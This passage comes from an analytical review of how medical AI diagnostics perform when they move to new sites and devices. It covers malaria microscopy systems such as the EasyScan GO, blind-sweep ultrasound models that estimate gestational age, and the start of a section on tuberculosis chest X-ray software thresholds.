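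At most eight of the 11 countries in Das and colleagues' study were new to the software, although they describe the results as performance at new sites in new countries. The sites were new, but *Performance of a fully‐automated system on a WHO malaria microscopy evaluation slide set* (Horning, Delahunt and colleagues, 2021), which used the same software version, lists Kenya, Thailand and Cambodia among the sources of the software's training slides.

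The trial collected 2,250 slides, of which 98 gave no valid result. An outside expert in Bangkok checked a sample of slides from each site for staining, thickness and debris, and the team used these checks to divide the sites into two groups.

| Sites | Slides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Parasite counts within 25% of the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,152 | 91.1% | 75.6% | 23% |
| Better slides | 1,464 | 89.1% | 85.1% | 27% |
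| Poorer slides | 688 | 94.2% | 51.5% | 17% |

Specificity was below the 90% target even at the sites with better slides. At the other sites, the software wrongly classified almost half of the uninfected patients as infected. All the sites had used the same staining protocol (fresh 3% Giemsa at pH 7.2 for 40 to 50 minutes), but this did not prevent stain shift.

Das and colleagues report that the human experts read the poor slides accurately. The trial gives limited support for this, because the experts' reading was also the reference standard and was tested only on the sample checked in Bangkok. An earlier trial in Peru is better evidence, because it compared microscopists with PCR, a laboratory test that detects parasite DNA, and found that their specificity was 100%.

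Sensitivity rose with parasite density, from 57% below 200 parasites per microlitre to 90% between 200 and 2,000 and about 95% or more above that. It was also higher for *P. vivax* (96.5%) than for the more dangerous *P. falciparum* (87.9%), whose small rings are harder to detect.

The machine's parasite counts were unreliable. For about 95% of slides, its count was between a tenth of the experts' count and twelve times as high. Counts of the same slide could differ by a factor of three when the same machine read it twice, and by a factor of about eight when a second EasyScan GO, in Bangkok, read it. This suggests some device shift between two units of the same product, although the slides may also have deteriorated between readings.

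### Why dirty slides cause false alarms

The software first picks out everything on the thick film that might be a parasite. A simple classifier discards the obvious mistakes, and a neural network classifies the rest. Some artefacts, such as grains of stain, always get through, so the software reports malaria only if the number of suspected parasites, relative to the number of white cells, exceeds a fixed noise threshold. The developers set this threshold by assuming how many artefacts a normal slide has, but slides at some trial sites had many more.

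Delahunt and colleagues' formula sets such a threshold at the average number of false detections per microlitre on a set of uninfected slides, plus a multiple of the standard deviation of those counts. If the counts follow a bell curve, a multiple of 1.28 gives 90% specificity.

Suppose the slides used in development average 40 false detections per microlitre, with a standard deviation of 20. The threshold is then 40 + 1.28 × 20, or about 66. A new clinic has dirtier slides that average 65, with a standard deviation of 30. The last column of this table is for a patient with 50 parasites per microlitre, of which the software finds 40.

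| Slides | Threshold | Specificity | Chance of detecting the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 66 | 90% | 76% |
| Dirty | 66 | 51% | 90% |
| Dirty, threshold reset | 103 | 90% | 53% |

The invented numbers give a pattern much like the trial's. Artefacts push uninfected slides over the threshold and help push infected ones over it too. In the earlier example, where a device added 0.5 to every score, resetting the threshold fully corrected the error. Here it restores specificity, but the counts also vary more from slide to slide, so a patient with few parasites is harder to distinguish from a dirty slide at any threshold.

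Das and colleagues say that the software sometimes flagged infected slides at the poorer sites for the wrong reason, which raised its sensitivity there. A rough calculation suggests that this could account for nearly all of the difference in sensitivity between the poorer and better sites. If artefacts alone push infected slides over the threshold as often as uninfected ones (48.5% of the time at the poorer sites and 14.9% at the better ones), the software would have detected 89% of infections from the parasites themselves at the poorer sites and 87% at the better ones. The same calculation for the whole trial lowers the 57% sensitivity below 200 parasites per microlitre to about 43%. The paper's discussion mentions 40% for such patients, without explaining why it differs from 57%.

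Artefacts may also explain why the software recognised *P. vivax* better at the sites with poorer slides. It separates the species largely by the ratio of early-stage to late-stage parasites, since late stages seldom appear in the blood of patients with *P. falciparum*. Das and colleagues suggest that artefacts resembling late stages led it to classify more slides as vivax, which was correct for the patients who had vivax.

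### What the false alarms would cost a clinic

In the trial, 43% of the slides were infected, because each site had to collect at least 80 positive and 80 negative ones. At that infection rate, about 74% of the machine's positive results were right. Many clinics see a lower share of malaria among patients with fever. If 100 of 1,000 such patients had malaria, and the machine's sensitivity and specificity were the same as in the trial, only about 30% of its positive results would be right.

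| Sites | Infections found | Infections missed | False positives | Share of positives that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better slides | 89 | 11 | 134 | 40% |
| Poorer slides | 94 | 6 | 436 | 18% |

With slides like those at the poorer sites, the clinic would tell 530 patients that they had malaria and be wrong about 436 of them. Some of those 436 would have another serious infection, such as pneumonia, which staff could overlook because of the false result. Even at the better sites, most positive results would be wrong. The estimate of infections found is probably somewhat high for clinics whose patients have fewer parasites than the trial's patients did.

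### The same system on other slides

The machine had done much better in some earlier tests, but the results are not strictly comparable because the software, hardware and reference standards differed.

| Test | Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand and Indonesia, 2016–2017 | Expert microscopy | 89% | 97% |
| Peru | PCR | 72% | 85% |
| World Health Organization (WHO) slide set | Experts' readings | 87% | 100% |
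| Eleven countries, better slides | Expert microscopy | 89% | 85% |
| Eleven countries, poorer slides | Expert microscopy | 94% | 52% |

Specificity ranged from 52% to 100%, while sensitivity was between 87% and 94% wherever the reference was microscopy. In Peru, sensitivity was 72% against PCR, which detects infections with too few parasites for any microscope to find. The lower figure is not a failure of the device, because expert microscopists there reached only 68%.

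The Thai site had already hosted a trial of an earlier version in 2014 and 2015. This may have improved the 2016–2017 result, because the developers had probably seen what slides from the site looked like.

The WHO set consists of 55 slides for examining microscopists, 35 of which test whether they can detect malaria. Horning and colleagues found that the EasyScan GO was right on 33 of these, missing two falciparum infections with fewer than 200 parasites per microlitre. It correctly identified all 20 uninfected slides, but with so few slides the true specificity could be as low as about 83%. The developers had tuned the final settings on their own slides and 48 others from the same slide bank, so the result reflects some local calibration, which the 11-country trial did not have. Horning and colleagues note that the WHO slides are generally of high quality and do not show how much preparation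 varies in the field.

Scanning and analysis took 54 minutes per slide on average, compared with the ten minutes WHO allows a microscopist. In the 11 countries, where the machine scanned less blood and only the thick film, they took 20 to 30 minutes.

In their trial, Das and colleagues graded the EasyScan GO on WHO's scale for microscopists, which runs from Level 1 (expert) to Level 4. It reached Level 2 for detecting parasites and identifying species, but only Level 4 for false positives and for counting parasites. The Level 2 grade for detection is too generous because, as Delahunt and colleagues explain, the grades assume infected slides with 80 to 200 parasites per microlitre and don't apply to groups of patients with higher counts. Only 102 of the trial's 969 infected slides had fewer than 200, and the machine's sensitivity on those was 57%, which would place it at Level 4.

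### Whether the proposed remedies work

As interim measures, Das and colleagues suggest setting a separate noise threshold for each site and rejecting slides that the software flags as poor. They reported no test of either measure, although they had saved the images, and no published trial of the EasyScan GO seems to have tested them since. The team could easily run a first test of the site thresholds on the saved images, by setting each site's threshold on half of its uninfected slides and scoring the rest of its slides.

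A clinic can set a local threshold using only uninfected slides, which are easier to find than infected ones and don't need anyone to mark parasites. Delahunt and colleagues recommend collecting a set from each clinic that includes clean and dirty slides. They warn that clinics with more variable slides will have a higher limit of detection, as in the last row of the invented example. A small set gives an imprecise threshold. If a clinic chose a threshold that correctly classified 45 of its 50 uninfected slides as negative, the true specificity could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%.

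The software may already have included a partial version of this remedy. Horning and colleagues describe a function that can adjust the thresholds when a slide has very many artefacts, and Das and colleagues used the same software version. If the function was active in the 11 countries, it was insufficient.

Rejecting poor slides would reduce wrong results, but someone would then have to make a new film or read the old one by eye. Around 30% of the trial's slides came from the poorer sites, where rejections would be most common, and clinics there might have no microscopist to take over. The warning could still help if it prompted a technician to filter the stain or spread a thinner drop.

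The developers disagree somewhat about whether the slides or the software are at fault. Das and colleagues, who include Delahunt, emphasise high-quality slide preparation. In response to complaints about "poor sample preparation", Delahunt and colleagues argue that microscopists diagnose dirty slides without difficulty, except in extreme cases. On that view, asking clinics for cleaner slides mostly accommodates a weakness in the software. Both groups favour software that adapts better to new sites, but Das and colleagues consider it hard to predict whether or when this will be possible.

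### A phone app in Sudan

A trial near Khartoum did set a local threshold, for a different system called Malaria Screener, an Android app from the US National Library of Medicine. A microscopist fixes a phone to the eyepiece and photographs chosen fields of the thick film, and the app searches the images for parasites. Its training images came from Bangladesh and Thailand. Yu, Mohammed and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-level performance evaluation of a smartphone-based malaria diagnostic application*, recruited 95 patients at each of two rural hospitals and used a Samsung Galaxy A10 and the same model of microscope at both.

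Yu and colleagues used slides from one hospital to choose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy. This recalibrated the app without changing the model, though they call it fine-tuning. They then tested the app on 85 patients at the other hospital, 40 with falciparum malaria and 45 without malaria. They left out patients with vivax malaria because the app could not yet detect it.

The app found all 40 infections but also flagged 22 of the 45 uninfected patients, a specificity of 51.1%. The EasyScan GO had almost the same specificity at the sites where it performed worse. Yu and colleagues attribute the app's false positives to the same cause, staining artefacts that were rarer in the training images.

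The local threshold failed partly because it was applied to a score that ignored the number of suspected parasites. The app gave each suspected parasite a confidence score, averaged the scores within each image, and then averaged the images. An uninfected patient with three grains of stain that closely resembled parasites could therefore get the same score as a patient with 300 parasites. After the trial, Yu and colleagues instead counted the suspected parasites and called a patient infected if the count passed a threshold. This reduced false alarms from 22 to 4 (a specificity of 91.1%) but missed three infections (a sensitivity of 92.5%).

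This large improvement required no new training, but the paper doesn't report which patients the researchers used to set the new threshold. If they were the same 85 patients, the result is too optimistic. Either way, it needs to be tested on new patients.

The team also ran a newer model, PlasmodiumVF-Net, on the saved images from both hospitals. They had trained it and set its thresholds only on slides from Bangladesh. On 189 patients with falciparum, vivax or no malaria, the unmodified model had a sensitivity of 86.9% and a specificity of 78.9%. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that their software generalises to other regions. Specificity transferred well, but the model found only 31 of 40 infections with 1,000 to 10,000 parasites per microlitre, a range in which a microscopist should miss very few. It found all the infections above 10,000.

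The WHO grades are even less suitable here than in the EasyScan GO trial. Yu and colleagues rate the app Level 3, or Level 1 after the change of method. But only one of the 40 infected patients had fewer than 1,000 parasites per microlitre, so the trial can't show whether the app meets the requirement of 100 parasites per microlitre.

The microscopists found the app only slightly quicker than reading a slide by eye, but nobody systematically timed the two methods. They still had to find and photograph each field when using the app.

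### Machines that prepare their own films

An automated microscope can reduce stain shift by preparing the slides itself. The miLab handles the whole process from blood sample to result and reads a thin film. *Automated microscopy for malaria diagnosis in a reference laboratory in nonendemic settings* tested the miLab on 400 samples from 2021 to 2024 and found a sensitivity of 92.1% and a specificity of 89.4% against microscopists' readings of thin films.

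That specificity is close to the target of 90% and higher than the EasyScan GO reached at its better sites. But a reference laboratory in a country without malaria transmission has skilled staff and controlled conditions, so the study is weak evidence about performance in rural clinics. The good result may be due to standard preparation or to the setting.

A thin film also limits how much blood the machine examines. Delahunt and colleagues estimate that the miLab scans about 200,000 red cells, or 0.04 microlitres of blood. About 2% of infected patients with 100 parasites per microlitre would have no parasite in that volume, rising to about 14% at 50 per microlitre.

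In *Diagnostic accuracy of an automated microscope solution (miLab™) in detecting malaria parasites*, Abdel Hamid, Mohamed and colleagues (2024) tested the miLab on patients with symptoms at the point of care in Sudan. Their case–control design recruited infected and uninfected people separately, so the mix of patients differs from that of an ordinary clinic.

### Reading blood without stain

The Remoscope, a portable device from the research institute CZ Biohub San Francisco, uses no stain or slide. It draws blood through a disposable channel 4.5 micrometres high, so that the red cells pass the camera in a single layer. The device illuminates the cells with violet light, which haemoglobin (the red pigment in blood) absorbs strongly. A young parasite displaces haemoglobin, so it shows up as a pale shape in a dark cell. A neural network classifies the cells as they flow past, and the device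 can check up to two million red cells in 12 minutes.

Even if the network misclassified only one healthy cell in 100,000 as infected, it would report about 50 parasites per microlitre in a healthy person.

Lebel, Jeyakumar and colleagues (*Remoscope*, 2024) tested three Remoscope devices in eastern Uganda in 2023, on 500 people who made 601 clinic visits. Each run used diluted blood and checked about 244,000 red cells, roughly the number in 0.05 microlitres of undiluted blood, which Delahunt and colleagues treat as the minimum volume. They calculated a limit of detection of 95 parasites per microlitre. With that as the cut-off, sensitivity was 83% and specificity 96%, measured against a sensitive PCR test.

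These figures depend on the cut-off, because the researchers counted people with fewer than 95 parasites per microlitre by PCR as uninfected. PCR found parasites in 68% of samples, but the published accuracy figures imply that only about a third were above the cut-off. Lebel and colleagues argue that detecting very light infections has little clinical value where most people carry some parasites. This is reasonable for deciding whom to treat, but the 83% isn't comparable with the EasyScan GO's 72% in Peru, where any infection PCR could find was counted.

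The trial was also not an external validation, because the training images included some from Ugandan patients and the team chose the strictest of three confidence thresholds after comparing them on the trial data. They excluded failed runs, samples with other malaria species and a participant with sickle cell disease, which distorts red cells. These exclusions are defensible in a first trial, but a clinic in Uganda will see patients with sickle cell disease.

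Removing the stain eliminated stain artefacts, but deformed red cells and debris stuck to the channel still caused most of the false positives. Lebel and colleagues suspect the powder used to dilute the blood, which did not always dissolve properly after transport and storage and may have changed the shape of the cells. This is another preparation fault that varies between places, although clinics could avoid it by using undiluted blood. In a laboratory test on a small group of healthy donors, undiluted blood gave an average false count of only three parasites per microlitre. CZ Biohub SF's *AI powers a better way to diagnose malaria* describes further tests with undiluted blood in Uganda and a planned study in Rwanda, a new country for the device.

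Another stain-free approach is much further from clinical use. *Automated Recognition of Plasmodium falciparum Parasites from Portable Blood Levitation Imaging* describes a phone-based system that photographs blood cells floating at their equilibrium height. The researchers tried it at three health facilities in eastern Uganda, but the infected patients had parasites in more than 1% of their red cells. One percent is around 50,000 parasites per microlitre, 500 times the density a clinic needs to detect.

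## Field trials of gestational-age AI with new probes and operators

Models that estimate gestational age have generalized better to cheap probes and untrained operators than the cervical and malaria models did to new cameras and stains. Gestational age is the time since the first day of the mother's last period, and health workers use it to time treatments and plan the birth. Many women can't date that period reliably, and the usual alternative is for a sonographer to measure the fetus.

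In a blind sweep, the operator slides the probe across the woman's abdomen along fixed lines, without searching for a standard plane or any part of the fetus. A common set has six strokes of about ten seconds each, three from the pubic bone to the top of the womb and three from side to side. Few of the frames would meet a sonographer's standards, but together they cover the fetus from many angles. A neural network estimates gestational age from the video, usually one short piece at a time, and the software combines the estimates into a single age in days.

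### North Carolina and Zambia

Much of the evidence comes from one cohort. Between September 2018 and June 2021, the Fetal Age Machine Learning Initiative (FAMLI), a project of the University of North Carolina with partners in Zambia, recruited 4,695 women in Chapel Hill and Lusaka. Sonographers measured each fetus on a hospital machine and recorded blind sweeps on both that machine and a Butterfly iQ, a battery-powered probe that connects to a phone or tablet. From June 2020, nurse-midwives in Lusaka with no sonography training also recorded six sweeps with the Butterfly. The researchers excluded the women scanned by the nurse-midwives from the training data.

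The reference standard was gestational age based on an earlier ultrasound or, for women who had in vitro fertilisation (IVF), on the date of conception. The table gives mean absolute errors in days.

| Test group | Women | Error, AI | Error, sonographer's measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries, sonographers' sweeps | 712 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| IVF pregnancies, North Carolina | 47 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
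| Midwives' sweeps with the Butterfly, Zambia | 249 | 4.9 | 5.4 |

In the main group, the AI was 0.6 days more accurate than the sonographers in North Carolina and 1.0 days more accurate in Zambia. Its error was a day larger on the midwives' sweeps than in the main group, but the midwives and the low-cost probe probably explain little of the increase. Sonographers who measured the same women on hospital machines also did worse than in the main group, and the AI was still 0.6 days more accurate than they were, compared with 0.8 days in the main group. The reference standard may explain some of the rest. Women in Lusaka's public clinics first attend at a median of 23 weeks, when ultrasound dating is already less exact, and any error in that first date is counted as error in every later estimate.

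Most Zambian clinics can estimate gestational age only from the date of the last menstrual period. In the midwives' group, these estimates were off by 17.4 days on average.

The training data almost certainly included sweeps from the Butterfly, because the training scans averaged about 18 sweeps each and a sonographer recorded at most 15 on any one device. These results therefore don't show that the model could handle an unfamiliar probe.

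### Google's test by probe and operator

Researchers at Google trained their own model on the same cohort, so their results are not an independent replication. Gomes, Vwalika and colleagues (2022) trained the model in *A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment* only on sonographers' videos. They tested it on American women scanned by sonographers and on Zambian women scanned by novices after eight hours of training. The sonographers' own measurements always came from a hospital machine.

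| Who swept | Probe | Women | Error, AI | Error, sonographer's measurements | Average signed error, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonographer | Hospital | 406 | 3.8 days | 5.2 days | −0.9 days |
| Sonographer | Handheld | 104 | 3.3 days | 3.8 days | +0.4 days |
| Novice | Hospital | 112 | 4.4 days | 4.8 days | −1.5 days |
| Novice | Handheld | 56 | 5.0 days | 4.7 days | −3.8 days |

Among 155 women whom operators swept with both devices, the AI's error was 0.45 days larger with the handheld probe than with the hospital machine (95% interval 0 to 0.9). A regression on all the data estimated the difference at 0.67 days. The AI therefore does lose accuracy on the handheld probe, but the loss is much smaller than the error of the still-image model in Georgia, which misjudged fetal heads by two weeks of growth on a handheld probe. The handheld probe seems to do better in the table's two rows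 for sonographers, but the women in those rows differ, and the sonographers' own measurements were also closer to the reference in the handheld group.

The bottom row shows novices using the handheld probe, the combination a rural clinic would use, and its result is the least certain. Gomes and colleagues had decided in advance that the AI would count as no worse than sonographers if its error was less than one day larger. For this combination, the AI was 0.4 days worse, with an interval from 1.0 days better to 1.7 days worse. The interval extends past the one-day limit, so the result from these 56 women is inconclusive. The researchers base their claim on larger groups that pool the two probes or the two kinds of operator. The FAMLI result for 249 women is stronger evidence for this combination, with the AI at worst about 0.1 days behind.

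In the same 56 women, the AI underestimated gestational age by 3.8 days on average, and the sonographers' measurements underestimated it by 3.4 days. Because both methods had a similar bias, it more likely comes from the women or their first scans than from the probe or the novices.

### The 2024 trial of 400 women

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of an Integrated AI Tool to Estimate Gestational Age* (2024), Stringer, Pokaprakarn and colleagues put the North Carolina team's model into the software of a Butterfly iQ+, a newer version of the same probe. They enrolled 400 women in Zambia and North Carolina during the first trimester. Novices with one day of training did the sweeps, and qualified sonographers measured the same women on high-specification machines.

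The AI's mean absolute error was 3.2 days and the sonographers' was 3.0. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that 90.7% of the AI's estimates and 92.5% of the sonographers' fell within seven days of the reference, and that performance was consistent in women with a high body mass index. Contemporary OB/GYN (2024) reports no significant effect of site, but a gap of 0.70 days between the two methods among women with a body mass index of 30 or more. Fat weakens the ultrasound beam, so a small probe may work less well in these women, though a gap of under a day would rarely change their care.

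The AI and the sonographers both had much smaller errors than in the earlier Zambian test. Better software was probably not the cause, since the sonographers' error fell as much as the AI's. Women who enter a study in the first trimester get a more exact reference date, which lowers the apparent error of any method.

The trial is good evidence that novices can replace sonographers in estimating gestational age. It provides only weak evidence that the model works with new equipment or in new places, because the training data already included scans of women in Chapel Hill and Lusaka and scans from an earlier Butterfly probe.

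### Another maker's probe and a new country

Google's team then moved its model to a probe from a different manufacturer. In *Generalisation and deployment of an artificial intelligence system for gestational age estimation*, Willis, Lee and colleagues (2024) evaluated it on blind sweeps from 824 patients. Without fine-tuning, the model lost some accuracy on the new probe, but its original lead over standard measurement was large enough that its error was still comparable to that of standard clinical estimates. After fine-tuning on a small number of scans, it performed about as well as in its original setting.

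In a later study, the same group adapted the FAMLI-trained model with local images from only one of the two cities where they tested it. According to AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age*, the scans came from 120 women in Chicago, half for training and half for validation. The researchers then tested the model on 192 other women in Chicago and 193 in Nairobi, all between 16 and 36 weeks pregnant. None of the operators had used ultrasound before.

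| City | Operators | Training | Error, AI | Sweeps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 2 | Handout, verbal instructions and brief demonstration | 4.1 days | 7.9% |
| Nairobi | 3 | Six hours of hands-on practice | 4.3 days | 1.8% |

Across both cities, the AI's error was 4.2 days, compared with 4.5 for standard clinical assessment. This met the study's criterion that the AI be no more than one day worse.

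The Nairobi result is the best evidence so far that a blind-sweep model can work in a new country without images from it. It agrees with the claim of Ahmed and colleagues, on much thinner data, that a cervical model needs images from a new camera more than from a new country. But FAMLI had already supplied many pregnancies from Zambia, so Nairobi may not have been a large population shift. Five operators are also too few to show how much accuracy varies among novices.

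The team revised the training after Chicago, and the rejection rate was lower in Nairobi. If each woman had six sweeps, 7.9% means about one rejected sweep for every two women and 1.8% about one for every nine. The study didn't randomise the training, so differences between the women or operators might also explain the gap.

### GE's model from three countries

In *Fetal gestational age estimation using artificial intelligence on non-targeted ultrasound images*, Benson, Walton and colleagues (2025) trained GE HealthCare's ScanNav FetalCheck on stored hospital images instead of sweeps. They used two million images from 78,531 pregnancies in Australia, India and the UK. All the machines were GE Volusons except for one Mindray model in India. For each image, the network estimates gestational age and gives an uncertainty, which is larger when the image is poor or unlike the training images.

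The researchers tested it on images of 742 other fetuses from the same archives. The reference was crown–rump length, the distance from the top of the fetus's head to its bottom, which a sonographer had measured between 9 and 13 weeks.

| Weeks of pregnancy | Scans | Error, AI | Error, sonographer's measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–14 | 190 | 1.3 days | – |
| 14–18 | 100 | 1.7 days | 3.4 days |
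| 18–24 | 278 | 2.8 days | 3.6 days |
| 24–30 | 92 | 5.0 days | 6.1 days |
| 30–36 | 82 | 4.7 days | 5.7 days |

The AI's error was 1.5 days in the UK, 2.2 in Australia and 3.5 in India. Sonographers' errors were 2.4, 3.7 and 5.4 days, so the AI's error was about 35% to 40% lower in each country. The AI's error was probably higher in India because something there, such as later scans, makes dating harder for any method.

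All three archives had supplied training images, so these are not tests at new sites. Benson and colleagues did run one test at a new centre, in the UK, on 99 videos. To imitate scanning without a plan, they cut each routine scan into five-second pieces and joined some of them in random order. The error on 36 videos from 10 to 14 weeks was 2.5 days, nearly twice the 1.3 days on still images. The centre and the type of image both changed, so the test can't separate their effects. Expert sonographers did all the scanning, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure accuracy on novices' videos.

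Eisenkolb, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐time gestational‐age estimation at 11–13 weeks using artificial intelligence*, have since tested the system on 285 women who came to King's College Hospital in London for their routine first-trimester scan. Certified sonographers moved the probe without aiming for any plane, and the system gave an answer every time, after a median of 23 seconds. Its mean absolute error was 2.1 days against the average of two crown–rump measurements.

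The AI underestimated gestational age by about 1.3 days on average, which a hospital could correct by adding a constant. Eisenkolb and colleagues also used a statistical model that allows for errors in the crown–rump measurements, and estimated the AI's error at 1.8 days. They attribute the drop from 2.1 days to those measurement errors, but the 1.8-day figure also excludes the 1.3-day bias. A rough calculation from their figures gives about 2.1 days including the bias, so a hospital would see an error of 1.8 days only after recalibration. Crown–rump length measured by experts was clearly more accurate, with an error of 0.8 days on the same scale.

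### The trial in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa

The GE system's first prospective test in Africa uses a new probe and new operators. *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system* (Swarray Deen, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to recruit 969 women at 13 health facilities, about 323 in each of three countries. Midwives with one day of training record six blind sweeps with a Vscan Air, GE's wireless handheld probe, which was not used to collect the training images. The software displays the gestational age on a tablet.

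Each woman has a first visit between 11 and 13 weeks, when an accredited sonographer measures crown–rump length with the same kind of probe. The protocol assigns her a random date for a second visit between 14 and 27 weeks, which spreads the scans evenly over the second trimester. The sonographer and the midwife do not see each other's results. At the second visit the sonographer also measures the fetus in the usual way, to help explain any loss of accuracy. The probe or the patients are likely causes if both methods do badly, while the software or the sweeps are at fault if only the AI does.

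The researchers will also measure how well the AI identifies women who are less than 20 weeks pregnant. The World Health Organization advises low-dose aspirin for women at raised risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, ideally starting before 20 weeks. A bias of a few days hardly affects the average error but would misclassify some women close to 20 weeks.

Recruitment was due to begin in April 2025 and end by the third quarter of 2026. The protocol, published in September 2026, describes the system's accuracy in these settings as unknown. The design excludes women who first attend after 14 weeks, as most women in Lusaka do, and includes no scans after 28 weeks.

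### Why accuracy held up

The FAMLI researchers think that collecting images on several makes of scanner probably helped their model to generalise. None of these studies tested this directly by training the same network once on a single machine and once on several. Varied training data did not completely remove the device shift when the model moved to another maker's probe. In *AI-enabled obstetric ultrasound* (2025), Global Health Labs, a developer that works with the Gates Foundation, says it has given device makers models trained on FAMLI data, and lists fine-tuning on each maker's own images as a critical next step.

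Ultrasound may also have an advantage over photography because its files can record how many millimetres each pixel covers, so software can bring images from different machines to the same physical scale. FAMLI excluded scans that lacked this information. A phone photograph of a cervix or a blood film usually has no such scale. These studies did not isolate the effect of this difference.

**Many frames per estimate.** A FAMLI scan contributed about 3,600 frames on average, compared with the single image that a head-measuring model uses. Researchers have tested the value of this abundance in a few ways:

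- Gomes and colleagues cut the protocol from six sweeps to two, which takes about 20 seconds, and the error rose by only 0.1 to 0.2 days in each of the four groups.
- Benson and colleagues shuffled the pieces of each video a second time, and in about 90% of cases the estimate moved by less than three days. That is less reassuring than they suggest, because the system's average error on the videos was itself around three days.
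- The gestational-age model from Global Health Labs ignores the order of the frames by design, so a stroke in the wrong direction matters only if it shows different anatomy.

Averaging reduces the effect of bad frames, but it can't remove an error that all frames share. Suppose each frame's estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 days. Averaging 25 frames cuts that to 2 days. If the probe also makes the fetus look three days younger in every frame, averaging doesn't remove that three-day error. Averaging many frames therefore helps explain why novices did well, but not why the models stayed accurate with new probes.

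In the London data, averaging two AI readings of the same fetus lowered the estimated error only from 1.8 to 1.6 days, and by the study's figures, endless repeats would bring it to about 1.3 days. In their summary, Eisenkolb and colleagues name variation between repeat scans by the same operator as the main source of error. In their results, however, a stable disagreement between the AI and crown–rump length in each fetus accounts for a larger share, and further scanning would not fix it.

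Pooled results from other studies also show smaller errors with video. The meta-analysis *Use of artificial intelligence for gestational age estimation* found an average error of 2.55 days for blind sweeps and 4.32 days for still images. The two groups of studies had different patients and methods, and the error for sweeps is lower than in any of the trials with novices. Only one of the 17 studies in the review came from a low- or middle-income country, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings*.

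These models estimate gestational age in days, with no threshold to cross, so a small shift in their output causes only a small error. Gomes and colleagues' second model offers a partial test of whether a threshold matters, because it reads the same sweeps but gives a yes-or-no answer. It detects fetuses that are not lying head down late in pregnancy, using a threshold the team fixed beforehand.

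| Sweeps | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital machine | 0.980 | 95.4% | 97.7% |
| Handheld probe | 0.970 | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| Sonographers | 0.972 | 90.7% | 98.7% |
| Novices | 0.992 | 100% | 95.2% |

AUROC barely changed with the handheld probe, but the false-alarm rate rose from 2.3% to 6.0%. Gomes and colleagues estimate that 3% to 4% of babies are in the wrong position at term. Among 1,000 women, 35 of them with a baby in the wrong position, the handheld probe would produce about 58 false alarms instead of 22 and detect about the same number of true cases. The intervals for the two specificities overlap slightly, so the increase could be partly due to chance. However, a shift in the model's scores would also produce this pattern at a fixed threshold.

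Estimating gestational age in days does not by itself make a model transfer, since the head-measuring model in Georgia also gave a continuous result.

**Checks on sweep quality.** Google's gestational-age model gives each clip of about a second of video a feedback score based on the model's uncertainty about the age. To combine the clips' estimates, the software weights each one by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). If a clear clip gives 150 days with a standard deviation of 4 and a poor one gives 170 days with a standard deviation of 16, the clear clip counts 16 times as much and the combined estimate is about 151 days, compared with 160 for a plain average.

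Gomes and colleagues checked that the score measures quality. In the test videos, clips with high scores had small errors, and clips with low scores often didn't show the fetus. They suggest that the score could prompt a novice to repeat a bad sweep, but their trial did not include such prompts, so it can't show whether they improve accuracy. *Automated Quality Assessment of Blind Sweep Obstetric Ultrasound for Improved Diagnosis* (2026) treats the sensitivity of these models to poor sweeps as an open question. It lists faults such as reversed strokes, incomplete coverage and a wrongly turned probe. Reversed strokes may matter more for finding the baby's position, because Global Health Labs' model for that task depends on the order of the frames.

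### Errors late in pregnancy

Both sonographers and AI make larger errors as pregnancy advances, because fetuses of the same age differ more in size and size becomes a less precise guide to age. In GE's test, the AI's error was about three times as large at 24 to 30 weeks as at 14 to 18 weeks. Google's model lost less accuracy than standard measurement did, and in the FAMLI main group the AI's advantage was largest in the third trimester, at 1.3 days.

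The increase in error with gestational age is hard to quantify for Google's model. Benson and colleagues give errors of 1.9 days at 14 to 19 weeks, rising to 3.1 days at 32 to 37 weeks. These may be medians. They can't be average errors for the whole test, since the average on sonographers' hospital sweeps was 3.8 days.

The FAMLI model systematically underestimated gestational age on the midwives' sweeps after 37 weeks. Its training data had few scans that late and very few before nine weeks. The researchers estimate that under 1% of women in Lusaka attend only before nine weeks or after 37, so these gaps affect few pregnancies there.

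More scans from a new probe would not fix the errors caused by poor fetal growth. A small fetus at 34 weeks can look like a healthy one at 32, so a model that relies on size will tend to underestimate its age. Standard measurement has the same weakness. Both methods would be less accurate where poor growth is more common than in the training data, and health workers might miss the babies who most need attention.

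## Tuberculosis X-ray software in different patient populations

Tuberculosis is a bacterial infection that usually attacks the lungs. Software can score a chest X-ray for signs of it, on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. Health workers then collect sputum from anyone who scores above a threshold, so the choice of threshold affects how many sick people a programme misses and how many tests it pays for. A laboratory confirms the disease by growing the bacteria (culture) or with Xpert, a rapid test that detects their DNA. Researchers have run the same commercial products on patients in many countries and checked the results against sputum tests, so there is unusually good evidence on how the software performs in different populations.

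Programmes use the software for triage (deciding which clinic patients need a sputum test) and for screening (looking for disease in people who may feel well). *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, a 2021 WHO toolkit, gives the share of people with tuberculosis as 10% to 20% in triage and usually under 5% in screening. The cases found in screening also tend to be milder.

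### One threshold in seven countries

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers enrolled adults who had been coughing for at least two weeks at outpatient clinics in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam. They ran five software products on the X-rays of 3,927 people, 897 of whom had tuberculosis confirmed by Xpert or culture. None of the developers had used these X-rays in training.

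For each product, the researchers chose the single threshold that detected 90% of the confirmed cases in all seven countries combined. For version 7 of CAD4TB, made by the Dutch company Delft Imaging, this threshold was 36 out of 100, and specificity was 73.8%. WHO's minimum targets for a triage test are 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, so the software met both overall. But sensitivity ranged from 80% to 95.5% between countries and specificity from 67% to 83.6%, and the software met both targets only in South Africa.

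The researchers then gave each country its own CAD4TB threshold, set to detect 90% of that country's cases.

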